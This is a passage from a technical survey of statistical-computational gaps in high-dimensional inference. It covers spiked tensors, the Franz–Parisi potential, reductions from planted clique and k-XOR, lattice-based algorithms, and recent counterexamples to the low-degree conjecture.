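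Detection is easier than recovery, because one can detect the signal by adding up all the tensor entries. The signal contributes about β·s^k to the sum, and the noise has standard deviation d^(k/2). For k = 3, d = 100 million, s = one million and β = 0.00001, the signal raises the sum by 10 standard deviations. Exhaustive search can also find the hidden set at this β, since it succeeds from about β = 0.000003. But the threshold for efficient recovery is about β = 0.000025, so low-degree polynomials cannot find the set.

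This problem has a sharp constant, unlike the ordinary spiked tensor, because all the non-zero entries of the hidden vector have the same sign. A product of tensor entries therefore carries signal even if some of its indices occur only once. The best polynomials sum products whose hypergraphs are trees. The number of tree shapes grows only exponentially with the number of edges, so each additional edge multiplies the signal strength by a fixed factor, and the threshold is where this factor equals one. In the ordinary spiked tensor, the number of useful shapes grows faster than exponentially, which eventually makes up for any constant.

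Below the threshold, the lower bound suggests a running time exponential in β^(−2/(k−1)), and a known search over small sets of coordinates takes about that long. If s is much smaller than √d, the sharp transition disappears, and picking the largest diagonal entries Y_ii…i finds the hidden set once β exceeds a power of log d.

Fu and Sohn also settled a question about random graphs that Schramm and Wein had left open. The graph has edge probability N^(−b), with b less than 1, except within a group of N^ξ vertices, with ξ at most 1/2, where the edge probability is N^(−a). Low-degree polynomials can estimate the group's members when a < bξ but not when a > bξ. Others had already proved the corresponding bound for detection, but it did not imply the bound for estimation.

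### The Franz–Parisi potential

Statistical physicists predict hardness using the Franz–Parisi potential, which seems unrelated to polynomials. Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced this function of the overlap t in the 1990s. It describes the terrain a local algorithm has to cross. Given the data, the vectors that have overlap t with the true θ have some total posterior weight. The potential is minus the logarithm of this weight, averaged over the data. A local algorithm that starts near t = 0 should move downhill and stop at the first local minimum. If the potential rises from the start, the algorithm stays near t = 0.

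This potential is difficult to calculate. The annealed version averages the weight first and takes the logarithm afterwards. For the spiked tensor it is, up to a constant,

F(t) = −log p(t) − λ²d·t^k,

where p(t) is the probability density of the overlap between two independent random vectors. For a dense hidden vector −log p(t) is about dt²/2, so F rises as long as

kλ²·t^(k−2) < 1.

The same competition between volume and signal creates the free energy wells that trap Langevin dynamics.

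Tsirkas, Wang and Zadik (2026), in *The monotonicity of the Franz-Parisi potential*, connected this picture to polynomials. For each degree D, they evaluate the slope of F at t_D, the overlap that two random vectors exceed in size with probability e^(−D). For a dense vector t_D is about √(2D/d). Inserting it into the condition above gives

λ² < (d/2D)^((k−2)/2) / k,

which is the low-degree bound again, up to the constant. They proved an equivalence for a broad class of problems with Gaussian noise and for degrees up to a power of log d. The annealed potential rises at t_D exactly when the best estimator of degree D has a squared correlation of at most about t_D^k with the signal tensor, up to powers of log d. For d = 10,000, k = 4 and D = 20, t_D^k is about 0.000016.

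The proof that a rising potential implies hardness assumes that the joint cumulants of the signal's entries are non-negative up to order D. This holds, for example, for tensors built from Gaussian vectors. The other direction needs only mild conditions on the distribution of overlaps. To prove it, Tsirkas and colleagues construct an estimator that averages many random candidates for the signal, weighted by degree-D polynomials of the data.

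For sparse vectors with random signs on their non-zero entries and s between √d and d, the equivalence implies that low-degree estimation fails when β is below (d/s²)^(k/4), up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, this threshold is 0.001 instead of 0.000025, because the signs cancel in any sum that uses an index only once. The theorem covers degrees up to a fraction of log d, slightly fewer than the usual rule of thumb requires.

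Because of this equivalence, the annealed potential and low-degree polynomials provably give matching predictions for these estimation problems, so the two predictions count as one piece of evidence. Physicists and computer scientists often noted the agreement as if it were independent confirmation.

Detection requires a different criterion. As Tsirkas and colleagues recount, Bandeira and others showed in 2022 that low-degree detection is hard when the area under exp(−F) between −t_D and t_D stays bounded. That area is the second-moment average E exp(λ²d·t^k), restricted to pairs of vectors with an overlap of at most t_D. In the sparse problem, the slope correctly predicts that estimation is hard, and the area correctly predicts that detection is easier.

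The original potential is less reliable than its annealed version. For sparse vectors with equal non-zero entries, it predicts hardness deep inside the regime where estimation is easy. Tsirkas and colleagues also construct a variant of the sparse problem with random signs in which only the annealed potential gives the right threshold. Physicists usually regard the annealed version as a rough substitute for the original, and nobody has yet explained why it should be the better predictor.

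## Do other hard problems imply that the gap is real?

The gap for the spiked tensor is real if certain variants of planted clique or k-XOR are hard. For single-index models, the corresponding argument covers only rapidly oscillating targets. These arguments are reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a fast algorithm for another. Unlike the lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, they apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but they depend on the unproved assumption that the starting problem is hard.

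### What a reduction has to preserve

NP-hardness is no evidence that the spiked tensor problem is hard. The reductions in NP-hardness proofs only have to preserve the answer, so the tensors they produce need not resemble a signal in Gaussian noise.

An average-case reduction must therefore also preserve the distribution of the inputs. It has to turn pure noise in one problem into pure noise in the other, and data with a signal into data with a signal. A small mismatch is harmless, because if the output distribution assigns every event a probability within ε of the correct one, the algorithm's success probability changes by at most ε.

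The reduction must also keep the signal strong. In *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020), Brennan and Bresler warn against reductions that add the difficulty themselves instead of taking it from the original problem. Their example is a reduction to estimating a sparse mean from partly corrupted samples. If the reduction corrupts the samples, it could just as well reveal which ones it corrupted, and the remaining problem has no gap.

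### Planted clique

The usual starting point is planted clique, the problem of finding m fully connected vertices hidden in a random graph of N vertices. The statistical threshold is about m = 2 log₂ N. At that size, the expected number of cliques of size m in a random graph with no planted clique, C(N, m)·2^(−m(m−1)/2), drops below one.

The efficient threshold is a BBP transition. Suppose a matrix has +1 for every edge and −1 for every missing edge. Its random part has norm 2√N, and the clique adds a block of ones with eigenvalue m. An eigenvalue of the full matrix separates from the noise once m exceeds √N.

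Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, still describe finding planted cliques of size well below √N as unsolved in September 2026. Their algorithms improve only the constant. An earlier method finds cliques of about 0.61√N vertices in time close to N², and theirs reaches 0.33√N in time of about N^2.37. Smaller constants take more time, as they do for the spiked tensor. One way to lower the constant is to guess a clique vertex and keep only its neighbours. A correct guess halves the graph but keeps the clique, so m/√N, where m is the clique size, grows by a factor of √2. A fixed number of guesses takes polynomial time, but reaching a smaller power of N would require order log N guesses, which takes longer than polynomial time.

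However, checking all sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ N vertices solves planted clique in time N^O(log N), which is quasi-polynomial rather than exponential. A reduction from planted clique therefore cannot rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for the target problem.

### Sparse spiked matrices

A short reduction leads from planted clique to a spiked matrix with a sparse hidden vector. It replaces every edge by a Gaussian number with mean μ and variance one, and every missing edge by a number with density

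2γ(x) − γ(x − μ),

where γ is the standard Gaussian density. In a purely random graph, edges and missing edges are equally likely. The average of the two densities is γ(x), so the output is Gaussian noise. Inside the clique there are only edges, so all entries have mean μ.

The formula for missing edges becomes negative when x exceeds (log 2)/μ + μ/2, which is about 7 for μ = 0.1. If μ is a small enough multiple of 1/√log N, noise entries that large are unlikely to occur anywhere in the matrix, so cutting the density off there hardly changes the distribution. Brennan and Bresler call such rules rejection kernels.

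The result is a sparse spiked matrix of dimension d = N whose hidden vector has m non-zero entries. If planted clique is hard for m well below √N, then this problem is also hard when each signal entry is of order 1/√log d. Exhaustive search works when each signal entry is only about √(log d/m), and picking out the largest entries works once each is about √log d. The reduction therefore locates the threshold for efficient algorithms up to a factor of log d, but only for vectors with fewer than √d non-zero entries.

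A tight reduction to sparse PCA, where one observes samples with a sparse spike in their covariance, took longer to find. Brennan and Bresler recount that a 2013 reduction produced data from a broader class of distributions rather than Gaussian data. A later one produced Gaussian data but gave a tight bound only for constant signal strength and a sample size near the square of the number of non-zero entries in the spike. Subsequent reductions removed these restrictions.

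### From hypergraph cliques to tensors

The hidden vector of a spiked tensor usually has no zeros, so a reduction from planted clique has to spread the clique's signal over all coordinates. Brennan and Bresler did this in 2020, starting from a hypergraph version of planted clique. The N vertices are divided into m known groups of equal size, and the clique contains one random vertex from each group. All hyperedges among the clique vertices are present, and every other set of k vertices forms a hyperedge with probability 1/2. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm detects the clique for k ≥ 3 when m is well below √N. Knowing the groups reveals less than 1.5 bits of information per clique vertex.

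The main steps are as follows:

1. Replace hyperedges and missing hyperedges by Gaussian numbers, as for the matrix. Divide the resulting tensor into blocks, one for each choice of k different groups. Each block contains exactly one entry with mean μ, in an unknown position.
2. Let B = N/m be the size of a group. Multiply each block along every index by a fixed orthogonal B × B matrix whose entries are all ±1/√B. Gaussian noise looks the same after a rotation, but the single raised entry turns into a pattern of signs that fills the block, with size μ·B^(−k/2).
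3. Put the blocks back together. The signs within a group depend only on that group's clique vertex, so they are consistent across blocks and form one hidden sign vector x. Random sign flips make x uniformly distributed.

The signal in each tensor entry is now

μ·(m/N)^(k/2),

which for m = √N equals μ·N^(−k/4). This is the efficient threshold for a spiked tensor of dimension d = N, up to the logarithmic factor in μ. For N = 10,000 and k = 3, the rotation spreads 100³ raised entries of size μ over 10,000³ entries of size μ/1,000, without changing the sum of their squares.

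The rotation depends on the groups. Without them, some blocks would contain several raised entries and others none, so parts of the tensor would have no signal. Some tensor entries, such as those with a repeated index, have no counterpart in the hypergraph, so a separate procedure fills them in.

In 2020 Brennan and Bresler knew of no reduction that derives the tensor gap from ordinary planted clique. They support the hypergraph assumption with lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and statistical queries, the same type of evidence that supports the tensor gap directly. But their reduction implies that any efficient algorithm below the tensor threshold, of any type, would also solve the hypergraph clique problem. Quasi-polynomial search also finds hypergraph cliques, but Brennan and Bresler's reductions still apply, with a small loss of signal, if the clique is replaced by a group that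 is only slightly denser than the rest of the hypergraph. Nobody knows a quasi-polynomial algorithm for that version.

### From k-XOR to tensor PCA

In k-XOR there are d hidden signs and n observations. Each observation names a random set of k indices and gives the product of their signs, which is correct with probability (1 + δ)/2. For n between d^(k/2) and d^k, the known polynomial-time algorithms need nδ² to be about d^(k/2), while exhaustive search needs only about d. With k = 4 and d = 100, the efficient threshold allows 10,000 observations with δ of order one, or 100 million with δ = 0.01. In the second case there is about one observation for every tensor entry, and the problem is equivalent to tensor PCA. Bresler and Harbuzova connect the two ends with reductions. They measure the density of observations by a number ρ between 0 and 1, with

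n = d^(k(1+ρ)/2).

The basic operation multiplies two observations. If one gives x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the other x₃x₄x₅x₆, the shared signs cancel and the product is an observation of x₁x₂x₅x₆, with bias δ² instead of δ. In general, two observations of order k that share k − k′/2 indices have a product of order k′.

The lower bias would be a serious loss if there were only one pair for each new index set. At higher densities, though, there are about

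M = d^(k − k′/2) · (n/d^k)² = d^(kρ − k′/2)

pairs, and combining them raises the bias to about δ²√M. If the original problem is at its efficient threshold, then δ² = d^(−kρ/2), and the new bias is

d^(−kρ/2) · d^(kρ/2 − k′/4) = d^(−k′/4).

This is the efficient threshold for tensor PCA of order k′. For example, with k = 10, k′ = 4, ρ = 0.4 and d = 100, there are 10^14 observations with δ = 0.01. Each product has a bias of 0.0001, but about 10,000 pairs contribute to each new entry, which brings the bias back to 0.01.

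A k-XOR problem whose δ is below the threshold by a factor of d^(η/2) becomes a tensor problem that is below its threshold by a factor of d^η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, an algorithm that solves the tensor problem below its threshold by any fixed power of d would also solve k-XOR below its threshold.

So far this shows only that each new entry has the right strength. The noise in different entries is not independent, because the same observation appears in many products. Bresler and Harbuzova have two solutions:

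- When few observations share the same indices, the reduction uses each observation at most once and discards the rest. It also reserves some indices for cancellation, so that the new index sets are uniformly random.
- When many do, it replaces the observed signs by Gaussian numbers and averages the products. The averages are entries of MMᵀ for a sparse Gaussian matrix M, and a new central limit theorem shows that together they are nearly indistinguishable from independent Gaussians.

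The table shows which orders k of the starting problem imply hardness at order k′.

| Starting problem | Target problem | Even k′ | Odd k′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-XOR, ρ = 0 | k′-XOR, ρ = 0 | k > k′ | odd k > k′, or even k ≥ 2k′ |
| Tensor PCA | Tensor PCA | k > 3k′/2 | k > 3k′ |
| k-XOR, 0 < ρ < 1 | Tensor PCA | k > k′/τ | k > 2k′/τ |

Here τ is 2ρ for ρ below 1/3, 1 − ρ for ρ between 1/3 and 3/5, and (1 + ρ)/4 for ρ above 3/5. For ρ below 1/3, reductions to k′-XOR also exist at every density between 2ρ/(1 − ρ) and 1, again from sufficiently high orders.

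The reductions to tensor PCA start from k-XOR at any positive density ρ, but not at ρ = 0, the version with constant δ that researchers have studied most. As ρ approaches zero, the required k grows without limit. With ρ = 0.1, hardness for tensors of order 4 follows from the hardness of k-XOR with k above 20, and for order 3 from k above 30. All the reductions lower the order or raise the density, so they don't show that the problems are equally hard, and a fast algorithm for k-XOR would not settle whether the tensor gap is real.

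### A lattice assumption for periodic targets

For some single-index models, the starting assumption is about the worst case, which is more convincing because it requires only that some inputs be hard. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied the target

y = cos(2πγ·z) + noise,

with z = w·x, frequency γ ≥ 2√d and noise whose size may shrink like any fixed power of 1/d. An exhaustive search learns it from about d·log(γ/β) samples, where β is a bound on the noise. A polynomial-time learner, even one that only slightly outperforms a constant prediction, would give a fast quantum algorithm for the approximate shortest vector problem. That problem asks for a non-zero vector in a lattice, the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors, that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. Song and colleagues describe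 its hardness, even for quantum computers, as a widely held belief on which lattice-based cryptography depends.

An earlier quantum reduction leads from lattices to a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). It provides Gaussian inputs x together with the fractional part of γz + ξ, where ξ is a small noise term, and asks whether these labels are related to the inputs at all. The last step applies the cosine to each label. Because the cosine has a period, losing the whole-number part makes no difference, and

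cos(2π(γz + ξ)) = cos(2πγz) + an error of at most 2π|ξ|.

The inputs stay Gaussian, so the result is a valid learning problem. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, no learner can outperform a constant on new samples, so checking whether the learner does so solves CLWE. The noise is essential for hardness, since a lattice algorithm learns the noiseless target from d + 1 samples.

The argument works for any smooth enough periodic function in place of the cosine, but not for the fixed targets used to define the generative exponent k*. At d = 10,000, the cosine completes at least 200 periods while z changes by one. Its k* is formally 2, because it is even and correlates with h₂, but the squared correlation is of order e^(−(2πγ)²), or e^(−158d) at γ = 2√d, up to powers of d. The sample size d^(k*/2) is therefore meaningless here. Nearly all of the cosine's Hermite expansion lies at degrees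 near 158d. For a fixed target such as z²·exp(−z²), an efficient algorithm exists, but the lattice reduction doesn't address whether it needs d² samples. Song and colleagues call non-periodic targets a challenging open problem.

### The assumptions after October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three prominent hardness hypotheses, but none of the reductions above uses them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present an algorithm, found by Anthropic's model Claude, that lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, so these refutations have no bearing on whether planted clique or k-XOR has one. The third, the exponential time hypothesis, held that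 3-SAT, a standard logical puzzle, takes time exponential in the number v of variables. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it, as OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) report. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2^O(v·log log v/√log v), which is still slower than 2^(v^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that when the number of clauses per variable is bounded, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over brute force on any formula small enough to write down. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would have closed every gap in this field, because it would also solve typical inputs, but a barely subexponential one is slower than the methods already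 available for spiked tensors. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, notes that the reductions from 3SUM remain correct but are no longer evidence of hardness now that the hypothesis is false.

Cryptographers still rely on the average-case assumptions. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) builds a public-key encryption scheme from planted clique and noisy k-LIN, which generalises k-XOR to other number systems. The researchers still knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques well below √N, and the only attacks they knew on noisy k-LIN needed at least about d^(k/2) equations. Their scheme relies on planted clique taking slightly more than polynomial time for cliques whose size is some power of N below √N. Their version of k-LIN has k growing at least like log d and only about d^(1+ε) equations,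 so assuming that it is hard is different from assuming that the dense k-XOR problems that reduce to tensor PCA are hard.

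## Where have predictions of hardness proved wrong?

Low-degree bounds wrongly predict hardness for some noiseless problems with exact algebraic structure, and since 2025 researchers have also constructed noisy problems on which these bounds fail. One of these, from July 2026, refutes the standard form of the low-degree conjecture. But none of the algorithms that solve these problems works on spiked tensors, or on single-index targets with noisy labels.

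### Parities

Let s be a hidden string of d bits. Each sample consists of d random bits and a label, which is the parity of those bits at the positions where s has a one. Each sample is therefore a linear equation for s in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than d samples determine s, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about d³ steps. Yet Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) recall in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that low-degree polynomials, statistical queries and sum-of-squares all fail on this problem. For nearly every small set of equations, all combinations of labels are equally likely, so any statistic of a few labels looks the same as it would if the labels were coin tosses.

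Researchers usually set this exception aside because a single wrong label typically changes the whole solution that elimination returns. Elimination therefore needs d equations that are all correct. If 1% of the labels are wrong, d randomly chosen equations are all correct with probability 0.37 when d = 100, so a few attempts are enough. When d = 10,000, the probability is about 2 × 10^(−44).

### Lattice reduction

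Until 2021, every known case in which a polynomial-time algorithm beat both low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds relied on Gaussian elimination. Zadik and colleagues then found one that does not. In their problem, each sample is an unlabeled vector x in d dimensions, Gaussian in every direction except a hidden direction w, where the projection w·x is exactly +1 or −1. The best spectral method needs about d² samples, and low-degree polynomials cannot succeed with fewer, up to logarithmic factors. The new algorithm needs d + 1 samples, and no method can recover w exactly from d − 1.

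It works as follows:

1. Since d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, compute numbers cᵢ, not all zero, with Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0.
2. Take the inner product with w. This gives Σ cᵢzᵢ = 0, an equation in which w no longer appears. The only unknowns are the d + 1 signs zᵢ.
3. Find the signs by lattice reduction.
4. Solve the linear equations w·xᵢ = zᵢ for w.

The third step looks as hard as trying all 2^(d+1) sign patterns. Instead, consider all vectors of the form

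(M·Σ cᵢtᵢ, t₁, …, t_(d+1)),

where the tᵢ are integers and M is a huge fixed number. These vectors form a lattice. A vector in it is short only if the tᵢ are small and the sum is practically zero, and the true signs give one of length √(d+1). The LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, finds a short lattice vector in polynomial time. Its guarantee sounds too weak to be useful, because for d = 100 the result may be about 10^15 times longer than the shortest vector. But with exact data one can make M so large that every vector is longer than that, apart from multiples of the right one.

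The same trick handles some single-index targets. In noiseless phase retrieval, y = |z|, the projections are zᵢ = ±yᵢ, and the unknowns are again signs. For the periodic target y = cos(2πγz), the label determines γz up to a sign and a whole number, so that

γzᵢ = ±aᵢ + Kᵢ, with aᵢ = arccos(yᵢ)/2π.

Substituting this into Σ cᵢzᵢ = 0 gives an equation with twice as many unknown integers, which LLL also solves. Song and colleagues proved that d + 1 samples suffice for both targets, fewer than approximate message passing needs for phase retrieval.

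Small errors ruin the method because they make the sum Σ cᵢzᵢ nonzero, and multiplying it by M then makes the correct vector long. Choosing a smaller M doesn't solve the problem. LLL may return integers as large as about 2^(d/2), so the sum must distinguish the right combination from roughly 2^(d²/2) others. By this count, the data for d = 100 must be accurate to about 1,500 decimal places. The proof for the cosine allows errors of at most about e^(−d³), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the errors shrink only like a power of 1/d, the cosine is as hard to learn as the lattice problems used in cryptography.

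"Noiseless" is ambiguous here, because the samples of Zadik and colleagues contain Gaussian noise in every direction except w. The noise therefore depends on the signal, and the algorithm exploits its absence along w.

### Hopkins's conjecture

Hopkins's conjecture of 2018 was written to exclude this sort of fragile algorithm. The data consist of one entry for every set of k out of N vertices. For k = 1 this is a list of N entries, for k = 2 a graph or symmetric matrix, and for larger k a symmetric tensor. In the form now in common use, the conjecture assumes that

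- under the null distribution (pure noise), the entries are independent and identically distributed;
- the planted distribution (with a signal) stays the same under any relabelling of the N vertices;
- for some c > 0, polynomials of degree up to (log N)^(1+c) have bounded advantage, meaning that their means under the two distributions differ by at most a bounded number of null standard deviations.

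The conclusion of the low-degree conjecture is that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the null distribution from a *noisy version* of the planted one, in which each entry is replaced, independently with some fixed probability δ > 0, by a fresh draw from the null distribution. In a stronger version of the conjecture, bounded advantage up to degree D rules out algorithms that run in time about N^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

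The symmetry condition rules out planted distributions that store information in special positions where an algorithm could look it up. The noise matters more, because it multiplies the contribution of every degree-j term by (1 − δ)^j, which for δ = 0.1 and j = 100 is less than 0.00003. Low-degree polynomials miss the high-degree terms, so one might hope that they miss little once noise is added.

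The conjecture doesn't quite cover planted clique. In a graph of 1,000,000 vertices with a clique of 1,000, resampling 1% of the pairs removes about 2,500 of the clique's 500,000 edges. This leaves a very dense group rather than a clique, so the conjecture, even if true, would imply only that finding such groups is hard. Zadik and colleagues conclude that low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds give no principled reason to believe that planted clique itself is hard, though they know of no lattice attack on it.

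### Codes in real numbers

Holmgren and Wein (2021) gave the first refutation in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* by exploiting the definition of the noise. Hopkins had allowed real-valued entries, each of which can store a lot of data in its digits. Resampling a small fraction of the entries leaves all the others, and the data in them, unchanged.

Holmgren and Wein take a random polynomial p over a finite field with N elements, whose degree is a small fraction of N. Each of the N entries stores a random position j and the value p(j) in its leading binary digits (the first 20 if N = 1,024). Positions that come up more than once get random values. A polynomial of degree m can take any values at m + 1 points, so any small set of entries looks completely random. But about 37% of the positions come up exactly once, which is enough for a standard decoder to recover p even if noise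 corrupts a few of them. Purely random data are almost never close to any such polynomial.

To fix this, they proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every real entry, which destroys the stored digits. They didn't know how to refute the conjecture in that form. They also showed that symmetry is necessary, because if the entries are bits in a fixed order, an ordinary error-correcting code is a counterexample.

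### A code hidden in a graph

For bits with full symmetry, the conjecture had no known counterexample until Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted its stronger version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They also hide the values of a random polynomial p, but in the adjacency matrix of a graph. Half the vertices serve as columns, and each column contains a random point α and the value p(α), written in binary across about 2 log₂ N rows. All other entries are random, and shuffling the vertices hides which ones serve as rows.

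If p has m random coefficients, any m − 1 entries of the matrix are independent fair bits. Polynomials of degree below m therefore have no advantage at all, and m can be as large as N^(1−6δ). According to the stronger version, detection should then take nearly exponential time.

A column is uncorrupted only if all of its roughly 2 log₂ N bits are. For large N this has a small probability, of order N^(−O(δ)), so most of the points (α, p(α)) are wrong. Ordinary decoding then fails, but *list decoding* still works because it finds every polynomial that agrees with a modest number of the points, even far fewer than half. Because the vertices are shuffled, the algorithm still has to guess which ones serve as rows, and in what order. This takes N^O(log N) attempts, or about 10^240 for a million vertices and 40 rows. That growth rate is far slower than exponential but faster than polynomial, so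 the algorithm did not refute the standard version of the conjecture.

Their second example concerns the largest eigenvalue, which most algorithms for spiked matrices use. Under the null distribution, the eigenvalues of a randomly rotated matrix lie between −1 and 0. The planted distribution raises one of them to a tiny positive value, such as a small power of 1/N. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two distributions, even after a fresh null matrix is mixed in as noise. Polynomials of degree up to about N^(1/3) cannot distinguish them. This contradicts a common belief that polynomials of degree slightly above log N can imitate any method based on the top eigenvalue. They can do so for a spiked matrix, where the outlying eigenvalue exceeds the others by a constant factor, though a factor of only 1.001 requires a degree in the thousands. Hopkins's conjecture doesn't cover the example,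 however, because the matrix entries are not independent under the null distribution.

### Points on a small subspace

Both of these examples look artificial. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural one, in which a small fraction of the samples lie on a low-dimensional subspace and the task is to detect this.

Under the null distribution, each sample is a d-dimensional Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale, a standard Gaussian number. In the simplest planted version, a sample is exactly zero with probability d^(−1/2), so a test can detect the signal by looking for zeros among √d·log d samples. For d = 10,000, that is about 920 samples, of which about nine are zero in the planted version. Under the null distribution, on average fewer than one of the 920 has a length below 0.1, so the test can still work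 if noise moves the zeros by nearly that much. It also tolerates replacing a constant fraction of the samples with null samples.

Jia and Vijayaraghavan proved that the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order √d/log d, because a low-degree polynomial varies too slowly to single out a tiny region around the origin. In another version, where the special samples lie on a line of unknown direction, all moments of a single sample match exactly up to a degree of order √(log d/log log d). The algorithm for this version looks for pairs of nearly parallel samples.

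The algorithms rely on *anti-concentration*, the fact that null samples rarely cluster in a small region, whereas low-degree polynomials are good at detecting unusually large values. The algorithms' success again does not refute the formal conjecture, which requires independent coordinates, because the coordinates of a null sample share a scale. But the samples are independent of one another and their distribution is the same in every direction, and researchers have routinely applied low-degree bounds to problems of this type.

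### A rank test

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the standard version of the low-degree conjecture as well. It constructs random graphs that satisfy every condition of the conjecture, and a test that detects them even after noise is added. The test runs in time N², which is linear in the size of the graph.

In the construction, every vertex i has a hidden point, a string of order log N bits. This point determines a longer vector vᵢ of order (log N)^r bits, where r ≥ 3 is fixed. Each bit of vᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of the point, computed modulo 2. Lists of values of such polynomials are known as Reed-Muller codes. Mao proves that one can choose the points and polynomials so that no small set of the vectors is linearly dependent. The value B(vᵢ, vⱼ) then determines whether i and j are joined, where B is a random bilinear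 form, meaning it is linear in each of its two arguments. A final shuffle hides the vertex labels.

A small set of edges involves only a few of the vectors vᵢ. These vectors are linearly independent, so the random form B gives the edges independent fair values. Polynomials of degree up to order (log N)^(r−1) therefore have exactly zero advantage, and for r ≥ 3 this degree exceeds the one the conjecture requires.

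The test has three steps:

1. Pick a constant times log N vertices as anchors and √N other vertices. For each of the others, list the bits that record which anchors it is joined to.
2. Extend each list by all products of up to s of its bits, where s is a small multiple of log N. The extended lists are the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the rank of this matrix by Gaussian elimination. Report a signal if the columns are linearly dependent.

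In a purely random graph, the columns are almost surely independent. In the planted graph, each bit in a vertex's list is a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of its hidden point, so a product of s of these bits has degree at most rs. Only a limited number of polynomials of that degree can be linearly independent. For example, the polynomials of degree at most 2 in 4 bits form a space of dimension 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, so any 12 columns of their values are dependent, no matter how many rows they have. Mao chooses the constants so that the dimension for degree rs is well below √N.

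Elimination normally fails with noisy data, but here it only has to find a dependence among *some* of the columns. A column is intact if noise has changed none of its original bits. For a small enough δ, the number of intact columns is still a power of N larger than the dimension of the space, so they are dependent, and adding damaged columns cannot change this. Any vertices can serve as anchors, so the test doesn't have to undo the shuffle, which was the slow step for Buhai and colleagues.

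Mao developed the proof with the help of OpenAI's models. GPT 5.6 contributed to the final construction and the rank argument, and GPT 6 helped reduce the running time to N².

| Counterexample | Low-degree polynomials fail up to degree | Running time of the test | Condition of the conjecture that it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and Wein, real entries | order N | polynomial | none, but Gaussian noise defeats it |
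| Holmgren and Wein, bits | order N | polynomial | symmetry |
| Buhai and colleagues, graphs | N^(1−O(δ)) | N^O(log N) | none |
| Buhai and colleagues, top eigenvalue | about N^(1/3) | polynomial | independent null entries |
| Jia and Vijayaraghavan, zeros | order √d/log d | polynomial | independent null entries |
| Mao, graphs | order (log N)^(r−1) | N² | none |

### What low-degree failure does imply

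In some settings, the failure of low-degree polynomials has rigorous consequences, which can be stronger than the conjecture. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, settled the case k = 1, where the data are N bits whose order doesn't matter. If the advantage of polynomials vanishes at a degree that is a sufficiently large multiple of log N, then once noise is added to the data, no test can detect the signal, however long it runs.

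The noise is essential even here. In a random string of N bits with an even number of ones, any N − 1 of the bits are independent and fair, so polynomials of degree below N cannot distinguish such strings from uniformly random ones, but counting the ones can. After resampling 1% of 10,000 bits, the count is even with a probability that differs from 1/2 by only about 10^(−44). The proof works because a test that ignores the order of the bits can use only the number of ones, which makes the problem one-dimensional. Graphs have no such simple summary, so the proof does not rule out the constructions of Buhai and colleagues and of Mao.

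For Gaussian matrices, the known consequences are weaker. Hsieh and colleagues show that no test based on the signed count of one fixed connected subgraph works after noise is applied. A signed count is the sum, over all copies of the subgraph, of the product of the matrix entries on its edges. One example is a sparse spiked matrix with unit noise in each entry, where the hidden unit vector has N^0.4 non-zero entries and the signal's eigenvalue is N^0.3. Exhaustive search needs an eigenvalue of only about N^0.2, while the known fast algorithms need about N^0.4. The theorem rules out all fixed subgraph counts in the gap between these thresholds. Ruling out spectral methods would require subgraphs with order log N edges, which the current proof doesn't cover.

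Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, study sparse random graphs in which each vertex has c neighbours on average. The signal is a randomly placed copy of a fixed graph Γ. For c ≤ 1, they prove that if the advantage vanishes at a degree that grows faster than log N, no test detects the signal after noise is added. For c > 1, they prove the same if the *treewidth* of Γ is much smaller than D/log N, where D is the degree up to which the advantage vanishes. Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree, and is 1 for a tree and 2 for a cycle.

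This condition comes from a trade-off in the proof. Chen and Li cut large patterns into pieces with at most D edges, which the low-degree assumption controls. Recombining the pieces introduces a factor of N for each shared vertex, but noise reduces the contribution of each edge by a factor of (1 − δ)². For N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1, the noise on about 66 edges offsets the factor from one shared vertex. A graph with small treewidth can be cut into large pieces that share few vertices, so the reduction from noise outweighs the factors of N. Some such restriction is unavoidable. For large c, Chen and Li construct graphs Γ with vanishing advantage up to degree (log N)² that remain statistically detectable after noise.

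A theorem with such a strong conclusion cannot hold for the spiked tensor, because between the statistical and efficient thresholds, low-degree polynomials fail but exhaustive search detects the signal. Adding Gaussian noise changes little. If fresh noise makes up 1% of each entry's variance, λ falls by only 0.5%.

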